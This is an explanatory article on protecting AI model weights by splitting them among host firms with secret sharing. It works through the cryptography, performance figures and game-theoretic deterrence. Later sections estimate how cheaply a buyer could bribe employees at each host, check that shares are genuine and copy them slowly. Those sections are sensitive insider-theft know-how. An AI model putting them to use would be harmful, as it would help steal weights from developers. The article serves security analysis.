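# Host firms and their employees: who has to be deterred when model weights are split among several hosts

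## What does it mean to split model weights among several host firms?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large language model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Secret sharing is a cryptographic technique that divides information into several shares, so that one share alone reveals nothing but enough shares together restore the original. A developer could use it to have several host firms, usually cloud companies, run a model that none of them could read alone. The protection fails if enough holders combine their shares, so it depends on what they stand to gain and lose by doing so. A holder can be the company or an employee who looks after its servers.

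### Why a developer would want it

Weights are expensive to make but cost little to copy. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips, a leading model takes millions of dollars of compute and months of engineering. A competitor who steals the weights can serve the model at almost no extra cost. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, ranks weights among the provider's most valuable assets.

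Developers still send model weights to other people's machines. Serving millions of users takes rented chips in shared data centres spread over many regions, and customers in finance, healthcare and government often want the model in an environment they control or audit. A chip normally needs the weights in readable form to run the model, so a host that runs the model can usually copy the weights. Contracts forbid this, and special hardware makes it harder. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that such hardware protection reduced throughput by only 4 to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. Secret sharing is meant to remove the readable copy altogether.

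With secret sharing, each host gets a file as long as the original weight file, and every number in it looks like noise. Cutting the file into chunks would not hide the weights in this way. Some deployments already run different layers of a model on different owners' machines, but without further protection each owner can read the layers it runs.

### One weight, two shares

Suppose a developer wants to split a single weight, 37, between two firms. All arithmetic is done on a dial with a hundred positions, so that 99 plus 1 is 0. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and gives it to firm A. Firm B gets 55, because 37 minus 82 is −45, which is 55 on the dial. The two shares add up to 137, which is 37 on the dial. Real systems do the same on a much larger dial. They scale each weight up, round it to a whole number and wrap around at a power of two.

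Firm A learns nothing about the weight from its 82. If the weight were 5, firm B would hold 23; if it were 90, firm B would hold 8. Every possible weight goes with exactly one possible share at firm B, and all are equally likely. No amount of computing power helps, because the 82 contains no information about the weight. Without the wrap-around, firm B would hold −45 and could tell that the weight is at most 54, because firm A's number is at most 99.

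This additive scheme needs every share to recover a weight. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme can work with only some of them. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form: the secret is the constant term of a polynomial, and each party holds one point on its curve. If any two of three firms should be able to recover the weight, the polynomial is a straight line. To split the weight 37, we place it at position zero and pick a random slope, say 20. The firms receive the line's heights at positions one, two and three, which are 57, 77 and 97. The dial now has 101 positions because the method needs a prime number. Any two firms can draw the line through their points and read its height at position zero, which is 37. One firm alone can't work out the weight, because a line through its single point could have any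 height at position zero.

This is a threshold scheme, written t of n, in which any t of the n shares rebuild the weights and t − 1 of them reveal nothing. The two-firm example was 2 of 2, and the line example was 2 of 3. Much of the literature uses t differently. In *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on running decision trees privately, t is the size of the largest group of servers that still learns nothing, so both examples would have t = 1. With a higher threshold, more firms would have to collude to rebuild the weights, but more firms also have to be online for the model to run.

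### Running the model without rebuilding it

Shares are easy to store but hard to use, because reassembling the model before each answer would undo the split. The hosts can instead do arithmetic directly on the shares. To add two secret numbers, each firm adds its shares of each, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying a secret number by a publicly known one is just as simple.

Multiplying two secret numbers takes a trick, and a language model consists mostly of such multiplications, weight times input. The standard method uses a Beaver triple, three numbers prepared in advance: random a and b, and their product c. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comet*, a system for private inference (running a trained model without exposing it or its inputs), lay out the steps. Here they are for the weight 37 and a user's input of 2, back on the hundred-position dial:

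| Quantity | True value | Firm A's share | Firm B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight w | 37 | 82 | 55 |
| input x | 2 | 61 | 41 |
| random a | 15 | 90 | 25 |
| random b | 24 | 70 | 54 |
| c = a × b | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| result w × x | 74 | 93 | 81 |

Each firm subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. The firms send each other these differences and add them up, so both get d = w − a = 22 and e = x − b = 78. Neither number reveals anything about w or x, because a and b are random and the firms use them only once. Each firm then adds up its share of c, d times its share of b, and e times its share of a, and firm B also adds d times e. Firm A gets 93 and firm B gets 81. These sum to 174, or 74 on the dial, which is 37 times 2. This works because ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b) equals wx.

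The hosts repeat this for every layer and send their shares of the answer to the user, who adds them up. No host ever holds a readable weight or prompt.

Yan and colleagues have a trusted third party supply the triples. That party knows a, which is 15, and each host sees d, which is 22. The weight is the sum of the two, so a supplier who colludes with a single host can recover everything. The hosts can avoid this by generating the triples together, using heavier cryptography. If they don't, the supplier is one of the parties who must not collude, even though it never holds a share.

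### How far the method has come

Exchanging all these messages is slow. Multiplication takes one exchange, but the steps between multiplications, such as softmax (which turns scores into proportions), need comparisons or approximations that take many. Yan and colleagues found that communication took more than 90% of the running time for models with about 7 billion weights.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, reported running LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with both weights and prompts secret, at around five minutes per token (a word or part of one). Two years later, Comet took 7.0 minutes to produce one token after a 512-token prompt on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while PUMA took 14.9 minutes under the same conditions. The servers in that comparison were connected at 5 gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, Comet needed 195 minutes and PUMA 723. For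 hosts in different companies' data centres, the quality of the link between them may matter as much as the protocol.

Newer systems are faster. SIGMA, a 2024 system that runs on graphics chips, needs 23 to 38 seconds per token for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, not counting the time to prepare its one-time keys. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same type that is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA on smaller models, but by default it treats the weights as public and hides only the user's input. The speedup comes from faster non-linear steps, and a system with secret weights could use the same method.

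The best overview of the field, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), audits 62 systems. The largest model in the sample run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters. That result dates from 2024, and public models have since passed a trillion. A 70-billion-parameter model has also been run, but with only part of the computation encrypted. The audit also extrapolates published performance figures to larger models. For one token from a 405-billion-parameter model, SIGMA's method would need about 384 seconds and 4.9 terabytes of one-time keys, and PUMA's three-server method would need about 2.6 hours. An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. The extrapolations come from fitted curves and could be off by a good deal, but no plausible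 error in the fit would close a gap of three to five orders of magnitude.

Splitting weights among host firms has been proposed for frontier models but is not current practice. A developer could be doing it secretly, but the costs make that very unlikely.

Most of the audited systems were not designed for splitting weights among several host firms. Das and colleagues class 43 of the 62 as two-party or client–server, and describe two-party protocols as running directly between client and server. The usual concern in that setting is that the client will learn the weights or the server will learn the prompt. Some of those protocols would work equally well between two outside hosts, but only six systems in the sample count as multi-server designs, and six more rely on a helper.

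### The non-collusion assumption

Everything so far assumes that fewer than t holders in a t-of-n scheme will ever combine their shares, and the mathematics cannot guarantee this. With two hosts, the assumption is that they never pool their shares. *MORSE* (2024), a scheme for computing on shares held by two servers, defines the assumption as the servers sending each other nothing beyond the messages that the protocol requires. In the example above, firm A may send firm B its share of w − a but not the 82.

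If firm A does send the 82, firm B can recover the weight with one addition. The model keeps running as before, and the protocol does not detect the exchange. Security proofs in this field assume that the hosts don't combine their shares in this way. With two servers the assumption is unavoidable, as *Silent Guardians* acknowledges, because two shares that could not rebuild the secret would be useless. Most systems, including 55 of the 62 in the audit, also assume that the hosts are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol faithfully but try to learn what they can from the data they see.

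The word "ever" makes the requirement hard to meet, because a model in service keeps the same weights across millions of requests. A share copied in March can still be combined with one copied in November, unless the developer has issued fresh shares in between.

Researchers mostly justify the assumption by choosing different cloud companies as hosts. Yan and colleagues write that designers usually select servers from different cloud platforms to meet the requirement. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), the model's owner uploads shares of the weights to two servers in separate administrative domains, such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS. *OnePath* (2024) gives the same pair as an example for decision trees. *Silent Guardians* suggests that neither cloud needs to know the other is involved, which would make it harder for them to find each other. *Panther*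 (2025) names Google's cloud alongside Azure and AWS and adds, in one sentence, that such firms would not risk their reputations.

That choice determines who the "parties" are. In the proof, a party is an abstract participant that holds a share and sees certain messages. The proof works whichever real actors fill that role, and some designers have chosen differently. *P$^2$RAG* (2026), a system for private document search, cites the example of Coinbase, which divides a secret between its own server and the customer's device, and Yan and colleagues note that a user with enough computing power can act as one of the servers. But when a large model is split among cloud providers, each party is a company, so "the parties do not collude" becomes a claim about how companies behave.

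Shamir had individuals in mind when he wrote "How to Share a Secret". The paper opens with eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Its business example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the signing key, and any three cards are enough to sign, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature. The threshold in that example is the number of people who would have to act dishonestly. If two clouds each hold one share and both shares are needed, the threshold of two is a number of firms, and it doesn't show how many people at either firm could copy its share.

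## Why would a host firm refuse to collude?

The usual answer is that a large cloud company would lose far more from a scandal than any buyer could pay it. Most designers of split systems give this argument only a sentence or two. Recent game-theoretic work turns it into a condition that a developer can check with numbers, and firms the size of Amazon or Microsoft appear to meet that condition.

### The informal argument

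*MORSE* gives the fullest informal argument that a host firm would refuse to collude. In its example, two cloud providers each hold shares of a user's data. If either reveals its shares to the other, the recipient has proof of a data leak. It can use privacy law to get its rival punished, and it can take over the customers who leave. Neither provider therefore has a commercial reason to reveal its shares first. The same reasoning applies to model weights, except that the legal threat would come from the developer's contract or trade-secret law instead of privacy law.

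Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG*, apply the same reasoning to hospitals and banks that query one another's documents without revealing the text. They add that colluding institutions leave traces, such as unusual messages outside the system, and that each risks being reported by the other. *P$^2$RAG* quotes Microsoft researchers, who wrote in 2011 that collusion may be physically impossible, too expensive, illegal or against the parties' business interests.

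Most of these reasons depend on someone finding out. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a cloud provider runs the protocol faithfully, because customers who detected tampering would stop trusting it, but also that the provider will try to work out what is in its customers' prompts. Both assumptions can hold if customers can detect tampering but not a provider studying data on its own machines. Handing over a share is more like studying data, because the protocol doesn't detect it. Exposure has to come from somewhere else, such as a leaked email or a suspiciously good rival product.

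The evidence argument has other weaknesses. Once two hosts have swapped shares, each holds proof against the other, but neither can report the swap without confessing to it, which could keep both quiet. Some researchers have designed contracts that reward the party that reports, including Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* and Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag (2019) in *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*. If the hosts want to sell the weights to an outsider, each can send its share straight to the buyer, who is then the only one with proof against both.

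Fear of betrayal by a partner can't fully explain why a host firm would refuse to collude. The decision also depends on how much the hosts could earn by colluding and how much they could lose if anyone exposed them.

### A condition for deterrence

*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) introduced the approach of treating the holders of shares as self-interested, rather than as honest or dishonest. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to calculate how large a penalty must be to stop a group of holders from selling what they jointly protect.

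Their main example is a blockchain on which transactions stay encrypted until the network has settled their order. This stops traders from seeing a large purchase coming and buying first. A committee holds shares of the decryption key, and a large enough group of members could decrypt the transactions early. Lin and colleagues ask what would stop such a group from selling that ability to a trader.

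A group of colluding firms, called a coalition, can be treated as one player because its members can pay each other, so only the totals matter. Suppose a buyer offers two firms 5 billion dollars, and one expects to lose 4 billion from the sale and the other 0.5 billion. An even split would leave the first firm worse off, but if it took 4.2 billion and its partner took 0.8 billion, both would gain. Comparing totals reveals this deal, because the 5 billion offer exceeds the combined loss of 4.5 billion. If the total loss is at least as large as the total gain, no division of the money leaves every firm better off.

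The loss is a one-time penalty, which Lin and colleagues call the coalition's exposure. It can include fines, forfeited deposits, lost future income and damage to reputation. If the coalition might not be caught, the penalty counts as the chance that someone traces the leak times the loss that follows. The model also assumes that a leak becomes public and ends the members' part in the scheme, so a coalition can leak only once.

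Time runs in rounds, and each round has its own secret data. Let v₀ be what the coalition can earn from access to the current round, v₁ what it can earn from the next one, and so on. Money that arrives a round later is worth a little less, so the model multiplies it by a discount factor δ, which is at most 1. Theorem A, the paper's main result, is that the penalty deters a coalition exactly when, at every date on which it could leak,

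exposure ≥ v₀ + δv₁ + δ²v₂ + …

The sum includes only the rounds that the leak opens to the buyer.

A coalition can leak only once, so a plan to leak is just a choice of date. Leaking on that date earns the sum on the right and costs the exposure on the left. If the exposure is at least as large as the sum for every date, no plan makes a profit. If it is smaller for even one date, the coalition can profit by behaving honestly until then and leaking. Groups with too few shares have nothing to sell, so they need no deterrent.

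### Why a leak that keeps paying needs a larger penalty

When a leak opens only one round, the condition reduces to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 rule that the expected penalty has to match the gain from a single offence. The coalition sells a long-lived key only once, but the buyer can use it in every later round and will pay accordingly.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a round worth 50,000 dollars and a discount factor of 0.95. Deterring the sale of a stolen key takes an exposure of 50,000 dollars if the key works for one round, about 185,000 if it works for four, and a million (50,000 divided by 0.05) if it works forever. A fine of 500,000 dollars with a 40% chance of tracing the leak gives an exposure of 200,000. This easily deters the one-round sale and narrowly deters the four-round sale, but it is only a fifth of what the permanent key requires. Blockchain designers can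 avoid this problem by changing the key often, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

Stolen weights seem closest to the permanent key. This is an inference, because Lin and colleagues study threshold decryption, where several key holders must cooperate to decrypt something, and don't discuss the theft of a hosted model's weights. The most similar case they discuss, in a short passage, is that of parties who train a model together under a shared key and could sell each round's model. But stolen weights share the feature that drives Lin and colleagues' result, because a thief can keep using them and can even fine-tune them (train them further for a new purpose), as *CloakLM* points out.

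The blockchain remedy of issuing fresh shares doesn't help much here, because it makes no difference to a buyer who already has a rebuilt copy of the weights. That copy loses its value only as newer models overtake it. The developer can speed this up by releasing newer models but can't force it.

The penalty therefore has to cover what the copy earns over its whole useful life. Suppose the copy earns the buyer 250 million dollars in the first month and 5% less in each month after that. The total is 250 million divided by 0.05, or 5 billion dollars. A penalty that matched only the first month's earnings would be a twentieth of what is needed.

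Lin and colleagues also warn that their condition gives only a minimum for secrets that were never meant to be released, such as ballots, because the leak can expose past rounds as well as future ones. Hosts that still hold shares of older models would be in a similar position.

### An example with two firms

In an invented example, two host firms hold one share each, and both shares are needed to rebuild the weights. The weights are worth 5 billion dollars to a buyer, which could be the stream of earnings just described. The sale has a one-half chance of being discovered. If it is, both firms are caught, and each loses 20 billion dollars in customers, market value and damages.

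| Billions of dollars | Firm A | Firm B | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer would pay, split evenly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Loss if the sale comes to light | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Firm exposure (half of that loss) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two firms together stand to lose 20 billion if they collude, but the weights are worth only 5 billion to the buyer. The buyer would have to pay more than 20 billion to make the deal worthwhile for both firms, so no deal is worthwhile for all three, however the firms split the money.

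The calculation treats a 50% chance of losing 20 billion the same as a certain loss of 10 billion. A more cautious firm would want more money to collude. The estimates could also be quite wrong without changing the result. With everything else unchanged, the deal would not break even until the chance of exposure fell to one in eight or the value of the weights rose to 20 billion.

The example is less safe if the hosts can sell more than once. If nobody notices a sale, they stay in place and receive shares of later models. Their gains grow with each sale, but each firm can lose its reputation only once, so the two firms together can lose at most 40 billion. Selling nine models at 5 billion each would bring in 45 billion, which would be profitable even if exposure were certain, provided that it came after the ninth sale. Lin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the first leak ends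 the coalition's role. They acknowledge that a coalition that could keep leaking after a single penalty would collect the value of every later round.

### How realistic are the numbers?

In *TEE-BFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) try to estimate the incentives that deter providers from colluding. All three work at Subzero Labs, a blockchain company. They model several cloud providers that jointly guard a secret inside protected hardware. They assume that a provider with physical access to the hardware can extract the secret, so its protection has to come from the providers' incentives.

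The estimated loss to a top-tier provider is 135 billion dollars. In studies of data breaches, share prices fell by 7 to 8% on average, and 7.5% of a company worth 1.8 trillion dollars is 135 billion. Fines are much smaller. The credit bureau Equifax settled over its breach for 575 million dollars. European data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's yearly turnover, which would still be well short of 135 billion for any cloud provider. The main deterrent for a cloud provider is therefore supposed to be the reaction of its customers and investors.

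The 135 billion is a rough figure. An average over many public companies may overstate the damage to a very large firm with several lines of business, and a share price can recover. But Shamis and colleagues point out that the breaches behind the average were mostly accidents, and that the market would probably react more strongly to a deliberate sale. Even if the estimate is six times too high, the loss is still above the 20 billion in the invented example.

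The chance of getting caught is harder to estimate. The 15% estimate is based on a 1991 study by Bryant and Eckard, which put a price-fixing cartel's chance of getting caught at 13 to 17% a year. Nobody knows how many cartels escaped notice, and a cartel that meets for years differs greatly from a single transfer of files. Stolen weights may also leave more traces than a price agreement, particularly if the buyer serves the model publicly. With 15% instead of one half, the joint exposure in the example falls from 20 billion to 6 billion, just above the 5 billion on offer. If each firm stood to lose 135 billion, however, the joint exposure would be 40.5 billion even at 15%.

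Shamis and colleagues conclude that a scheme that needs three of five providers could protect secrets worth about 1.19 trillion dollars. They assume that colluders collect only about 6% of the total value before someone notices or the leak closes. That fits financial markets, where colluders who can see secret orders have to trade on them over time, but a buyer who rebuilds model weights has all of them at once. If colluders can capture the full value, the same formula gives about 71 billion dollars, which is much less but still a lot for one model.

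Their model also makes collusion less attractive than Lin and colleagues' does, because providers keep the prize only if nobody catches them. In the invented example, each firm would then expect to gain 1.25 billion instead of 2.5 billion, against the same expected loss of 10 billion. The model also includes the risk that sounding out another provider exposes a firm before there is any deal, so a firm that expects the others to refuse does best to keep quiet. This accounts for the worry in *MORSE* about going first.

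### Which firms count

With more than two hosts, the condition has to hold for every group large enough to rebuild the weights. If the weights are worth 5 billion and every firm has the same exposure, each firm needs an exposure of 5 billion divided by the threshold. This is 2.5 billion per firm in a 2-of-2 scheme and about 1.7 billion in a 3-of-5 scheme, so a higher threshold reduces the exposure each firm needs.

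Real hosts differ in size, and a buyer would start with the ones that have the least to lose. Shamis and colleagues model this by letting a coalition recruit the providers with the smallest penalties. Suppose a developer uses a 2-of-4 scheme with two giant clouds and two small hosting companies, and each small company stands to lose 1 billion. The two small companies could sell their shares of the weights for a total of 5 billion and come out 3 billion ahead, however much the giants' reputations are worth. Adding a small provider to get more computing capacity can therefore weaken a scheme that was safe with the large providers alone.

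If a developer chooses only large, well-known firms and requires enough of them to reconstruct the weights, there is a strong argument that the firms would refuse to collude. Their expected losses from colluding are large relative to any plausible price for one model, even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about detection.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The argument so far treats each host firm as one decision-maker. In the example, one person compares 2.5 billion with 10 billion and refuses on behalf of the whole company. Lin and colleagues go further and treat the entire coalition as one player. Their condition is harder to meet because the firms can settle any differences with money, but their approach doesn't allow for disagreement inside a firm.

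The calculation also assumes that a firm's management knows about the offer. Management can't weigh the consequences of a sale it hasn't heard about, however severe they are.

Finally, a firm that sells its share both receives the payment and bears the penalty. Firm A would receive 2.5 billion and risk 20 billion of its own money. An engineer who sold a copy of firm A's share would keep the payment, but firm A would have to pay almost all of the 20 billion.

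## Why can the same arrangement fail when an employee decides?

An engineer caught selling firm A's share might lose a job, savings and some years of freedom, but nothing close to the firm's 20 billion dollars. The case against relying on the firms' incentives starts from that difference:

1. At each host firm, one person or a small group can copy the firm's share without management's approval.
2. That person weighs a bribe against a personal loss, and the firm's loss hardly counts.
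3. The personal loss is tiny compared with what the weights are worth to a buyer.
4. One buyer can make a separate deal with an insider at each of t firms.
5. A buyer can therefore rebuild the weights for far less than they are worth, even if every host firm would refuse to sell.

The conclusion follows if the first four steps hold.

### Can one person copy a share?

The cryptography doesn't prevent an employee from stealing a host's share, because the host has to load the share onto its machines to compute with it, and people run those machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and warns that an insider could take years of research in minutes.

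A share of a very large model would take longer to copy. A trillion weights stored as 8-byte numbers fill 8 terabytes, which would take almost two hours to send over a 10-gigabit line. Someone may notice that much traffic. But the weights of a model in service don't change, so a thief could spread the copying over a month at about 3 megabytes per second.

No one has tested this on real hosts, because developers don't currently split frontier weights. The closest evidence concerns the staff of AI developers. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring,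 because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

A careful host might require two or three people to approve any access to the share. The buyer then has to pay all of them, which raises the price but doesn't change the rest of the argument.

### What would one insider accept?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, which also contains the rule that a penalty must match the gain, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be by using their time and resources in other ways. The gain can be partly psychological, and the punishment is counted as a sum of money. For prison, that sum is the lost earnings plus the value the person puts on lost freedom, so the same sentence is a larger punishment for a well-paid engineer than for a poorly paid one.

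For an insider, let B be the bribe, q the chance of getting caught, D the personal loss in that case and m the moral cost, meaning the amount of money that would just make up for the guilt. Refusing leaves the insider where he or she started. An insider who accepts, and who keeps the money even if caught, gains B, expects to lose qD and bears m for certain. Accepting is the better choice when

B > qD + m

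The right-hand side is the acceptance price. If a caught insider has to give up the bribe, he or she keeps B only with probability 1 − q. Accepting then pays when (1 − q)B is greater than qD + m, so the price rises to

(qD + m) / (1 − q)

Other models of bribery have the same structure. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) describes officials who, if an audit exposes them, lose their salary but keep the bribe, so a briber has to offer at least the salary times the chance of exposure. Spengler (2012) also subtracts expected penalties from the bribe, but adds a moral payoff for returning a favour. An insider who has already taken money may feel bound to deliver, which works against m.

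Suppose that each of the two host firms in the running example has an engineer who can copy its share. Each engineer earns 400,000 dollars a year and would lose 15 years of pay, or 6 million dollars, if caught. Fines and prison are as bad as losing another 4 million, so D is 10 million. The chance of getting caught is one half, as it was for the firms, and m is zero. The acceptance price is 5 million dollars if a caught engineer keeps the bribe and 10 million if a caught engineer forfeits it.

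Paying two engineers would cost the buyer 10 to 20 million dollars, which is 0.2 to 0.4% of the 5 billion that the weights are worth to the buyer and at most 0.1% of the two firms' joint exposure of 20 billion. Neither formula includes what each firm would lose.

These figures depend heavily on the chance of getting caught and on whether a caught insider can keep the money:

| Chance of getting caught | Price if the bribe is kept | Price if a caught insider forfeits it |
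|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
| 50% | 5 million | 10 million |
| 90% | 9 million | 90 million |
| 99% | 9.9 million | 990 million |

If an insider who is caught keeps the bribe, the price of bribing them can't exceed their personal loss of 10 million, however good the detection is. If the bribe is forfeited, the price has no upper limit, but bribing two insiders would cost 5 billion only if the chance of catching each of them were above 99.6%. Forfeiture also requires the authorities to find the money.

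Most people, like a cautious firm, would want extra money for taking the risk. Suppose the engineer's lifetime wealth, including future pay, is 12 million dollars, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to him or her. The bribe must then be 6 million instead of 5 million if the engineer keeps it, and 60 million instead of 10 million if he or she has to forfeit it. Bribing two such engineers would cost up to 120 million, or only 2.4% of what the weights are worth.

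Setting the moral cost m to zero favours the buyer, because many engineers would refuse any sum, making their m in effect infinite. But the buyer needs only one willing person, or one willing group, at each firm, and can also try to lower m. Sella Nevo, a security researcher, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that skilled recruiters rarely ask people to betray their values, and instead build a story that fits what the person already believes. A recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI should be free for everyone that the weights will go to a group with the same goal.

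Nevo also describes recruiters who ask for small favours and later threaten to report them, and governments that threaten people's families. If refusing would leave the insider worse off by an amount R, the acceptance price falls to qD + m − R. This can be zero or less, in which case the buyer may get the share without paying anything.

### What would enough shares cost?

The corruption cost of a t-of-n scheme is the least that a buyer must pay to get t shares. Each firm's price is the smallest total that a group of people able to release its share would accept, and the corruption cost is the sum of the t lowest prices. Management is one of the groups that can release a share, and its price is the firm exposure.

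Here is an invented 2-of-4 scheme:

| Host | Firm exposure | Cheapest group | Price of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large cloud | 10 billion | one administrator | 3 million |
| Second large cloud | 10 billion | two engineers | 12 million |
| First small host | 0.5 billion | one engineer | 5 million |
| Second small host | 0.5 billion | the owner, who runs the servers alone | 500 million |

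The corruption cost is 8 million dollars, the total for bribing the administrator at the first large cloud and the engineer at the first small host. A buyer who had to deal with the firms themselves would choose the two small hosts and pay a billion dollars. In this example, one of the firms with the most to lose is the easiest place to buy a share. This can easily happen in practice, because a large firm may have more people with access, and the buyer needs to bribe only the cheapest of them.

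If every host's revenue doubled, the firms' exposures might double too, but the corruption cost would stay the same unless the insiders' own losses also grew. Better pay would raise that cost a little, since a well-paid engineer has more to lose. Raising the threshold raises it in proportion to the number of insiders required. At 5 million dollars per insider, a thousand insiders would have to be required for the corruption cost to match the value of the weights.

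Putting an employee's loss into a formula designed for firms has a similar effect. Shamis and colleagues calculate $1.19 trillion for a 3-of-5 scheme in which each provider would lose $135 billion. With a personal loss of $10 million instead, the result is $88 million. It falls to $5.3 million, or about $1.8 million per insider, if the colluders capture the full value, as someone with a complete copy of the weights would.

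### One buyer and several sellers

The insiders at the two firms don't need to know each other. A buyer can approach them months apart and combine the two shares without their help. The firms never collude, and their managers may never find out that anything has left their data centres.

Most of the reasons for expecting hosts not to collude, such as the fear in *MORSE* of handing evidence to a competitor, concern contact between the hosts, but they have no contact when the employees decide separately. The Microsoft researchers whom *P$^2$RAG* quotes also argued that attackers who break into different systems independently may be unable to coordinate. That is a good argument about attackers who don't know of each other, but it doesn't apply when one buyer pays both.

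Keeping the hosts' identities secret would make the buyer's search harder. *Silent Guardians* suggests that neither cloud needs to know about the other, since the servers in its scheme don't have to exchange messages. But in systems like Comet, the hosts exchange data throughout the computation, so network staff at each firm can see where the traffic goes.

The buyer also faces difficulties, one of which is that the first insider might accept and the second refuse, leaving the buyer with a useless share. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) analyses an outsider who offers bribes to the operators of a blockchain, who are tempted if the bribe exceeds the reward for following the rules. If the briber's budget is limited, a stable outcome can be that some operators accept, but too few for the attack to work. With model weights, the budget is much less of an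 obstacle. Suppose the buyer pays 10 million dollars for firm A's share and then has only a one in ten chance of buying firm B's for the same price. The expected cost is 11 million dollars and the expected gain is 500 million.

Bribery also requires trust, because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Lambsdorff, in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, suggests that governments could punish officials only mildly for taking a bribe up front, so that bribers have more reason to fear the official will take the money and do nothing. Cheating is especially easy with secret shares because they look like noise. An insider could sell a file of random numbers, and the buyer couldn't tell from that file alone.

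The buyer can check for fake shares by first asking both insiders for their shares of one small part of the model. If both shares are genuine, they add up to plausible weights, most of them close to zero. If either is fake, the sums are spread evenly over the whole range of possible values. The insiders still have to trust the buyer to pay for the rest, but the buyer could pay in instalments.

The most serious difficulty is that the buyer can get caught too. Corruption cost includes only the bribes, while Spengler's model also includes a penalty for the briber. A rival AI company that used stolen weights would risk its reputation. If it faced a 50% chance of losing $20 billion, it would have no reason to steal weights worth $5 billion, however small the bribes were.

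The argument is therefore stronger for buyers with little to lose from exposure, such as states and criminal groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that push AI companies towards caution. Such buyers may also want the weights for non-commercial reasons. A report by the policy institute RAND warns that stolen weights would give an attacker a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model, and what a state would pay for that has no obvious connection to the revenue the model could earn.

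### Who bears the loss?

Whether a bribe succeeds depends on how much of the loss falls on the person who decides, so comparing the bribe with the firm's revenue, as people sometimes do, proves nothing by itself. If one person owned an entire cloud company with yearly sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars and also controlled its share of the weights, that person would refuse a $10 million bribe because the $20 billion loss would be their own. An engineer at a hosting company with yearly sales of $8 million might accept a $5 million bribe, more than half of the company's revenue, because the engineer would bear little of the company's loss.

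If an insider who gets caught bears a fraction s of the firm's loss L but keeps the bribe, the acceptance price becomes q(D + sL) + m. In the running example, each of the two engineers would have to bear about a quarter of the firm's 20 billion dollar loss before bribing both would cost as much as the weights are worth.

Employees do own shares in their companies, but too few to bear much of the firm's loss. An engineer with a million dollars of stock in a 1.8 trillion dollar company owns less than a millionth of it. If the share price fell by 7.5%, the average that Shamis and colleagues use, the engineer would lose 75,000 dollars. With a one-half chance of exposure, this adds 37,500 dollars to a price of 5 million. The company could also sue, but it can't collect more than the engineer has. The firm's loss can also matter to an engineer who cares about the company and its staff, which raises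 m.

Some blockchain systems solve this problem by making the people who decide post the money themselves. In *Intercloud* (2026), each member of a group that protects a stream of transactions deposits a stake, and a rational member accepts only a bribe larger than that stake. The stakes add up to at least the value of the stream, and an attacker has to bribe more than two-thirds of the members, so an attack costs more than two-thirds of what it could steal. A host firm's reputation resembles such a deposit, but it belongs to the shareholders, so an engineer who sells the firm's share of the weights bears none of the loss.

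A small bribe doesn't imply small damage either, because its size reflects what the recipient would accept. Dahan Katz and Libson (2024) call this the official's "reservation price" and argue that officials with a low reservation price do more expected harm than those with a high one.

### Is splitting still better than using a single host?

Splitting the weights raises the buyer's cost because the buyer needs t insiders instead of one. In the running example, the buyer would pay 5 to 10 million dollars with a single host, 10 to 20 million with two hosts, and 15 to 30 million with a 3-of-5 scheme.

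Each insider may also demand a larger bribe. In the model by Shamis and colleagues, every participant adds to the chance of detection, so a group of K people escapes with probability (1 − q)^K, where q is the chance that any one of them is caught acting alone. Two engineers who each had a one-half chance of getting caught alone would both face a three-quarters chance if catching one led investigators to the other. The bribe each would demand would rise from 5 to 7.5 million dollars if they kept it when caught, and from 10 to 30 million if they forfeited it. The pair would cost 15 to 60 million in total, still at most 1.2% of what the weights are worth.

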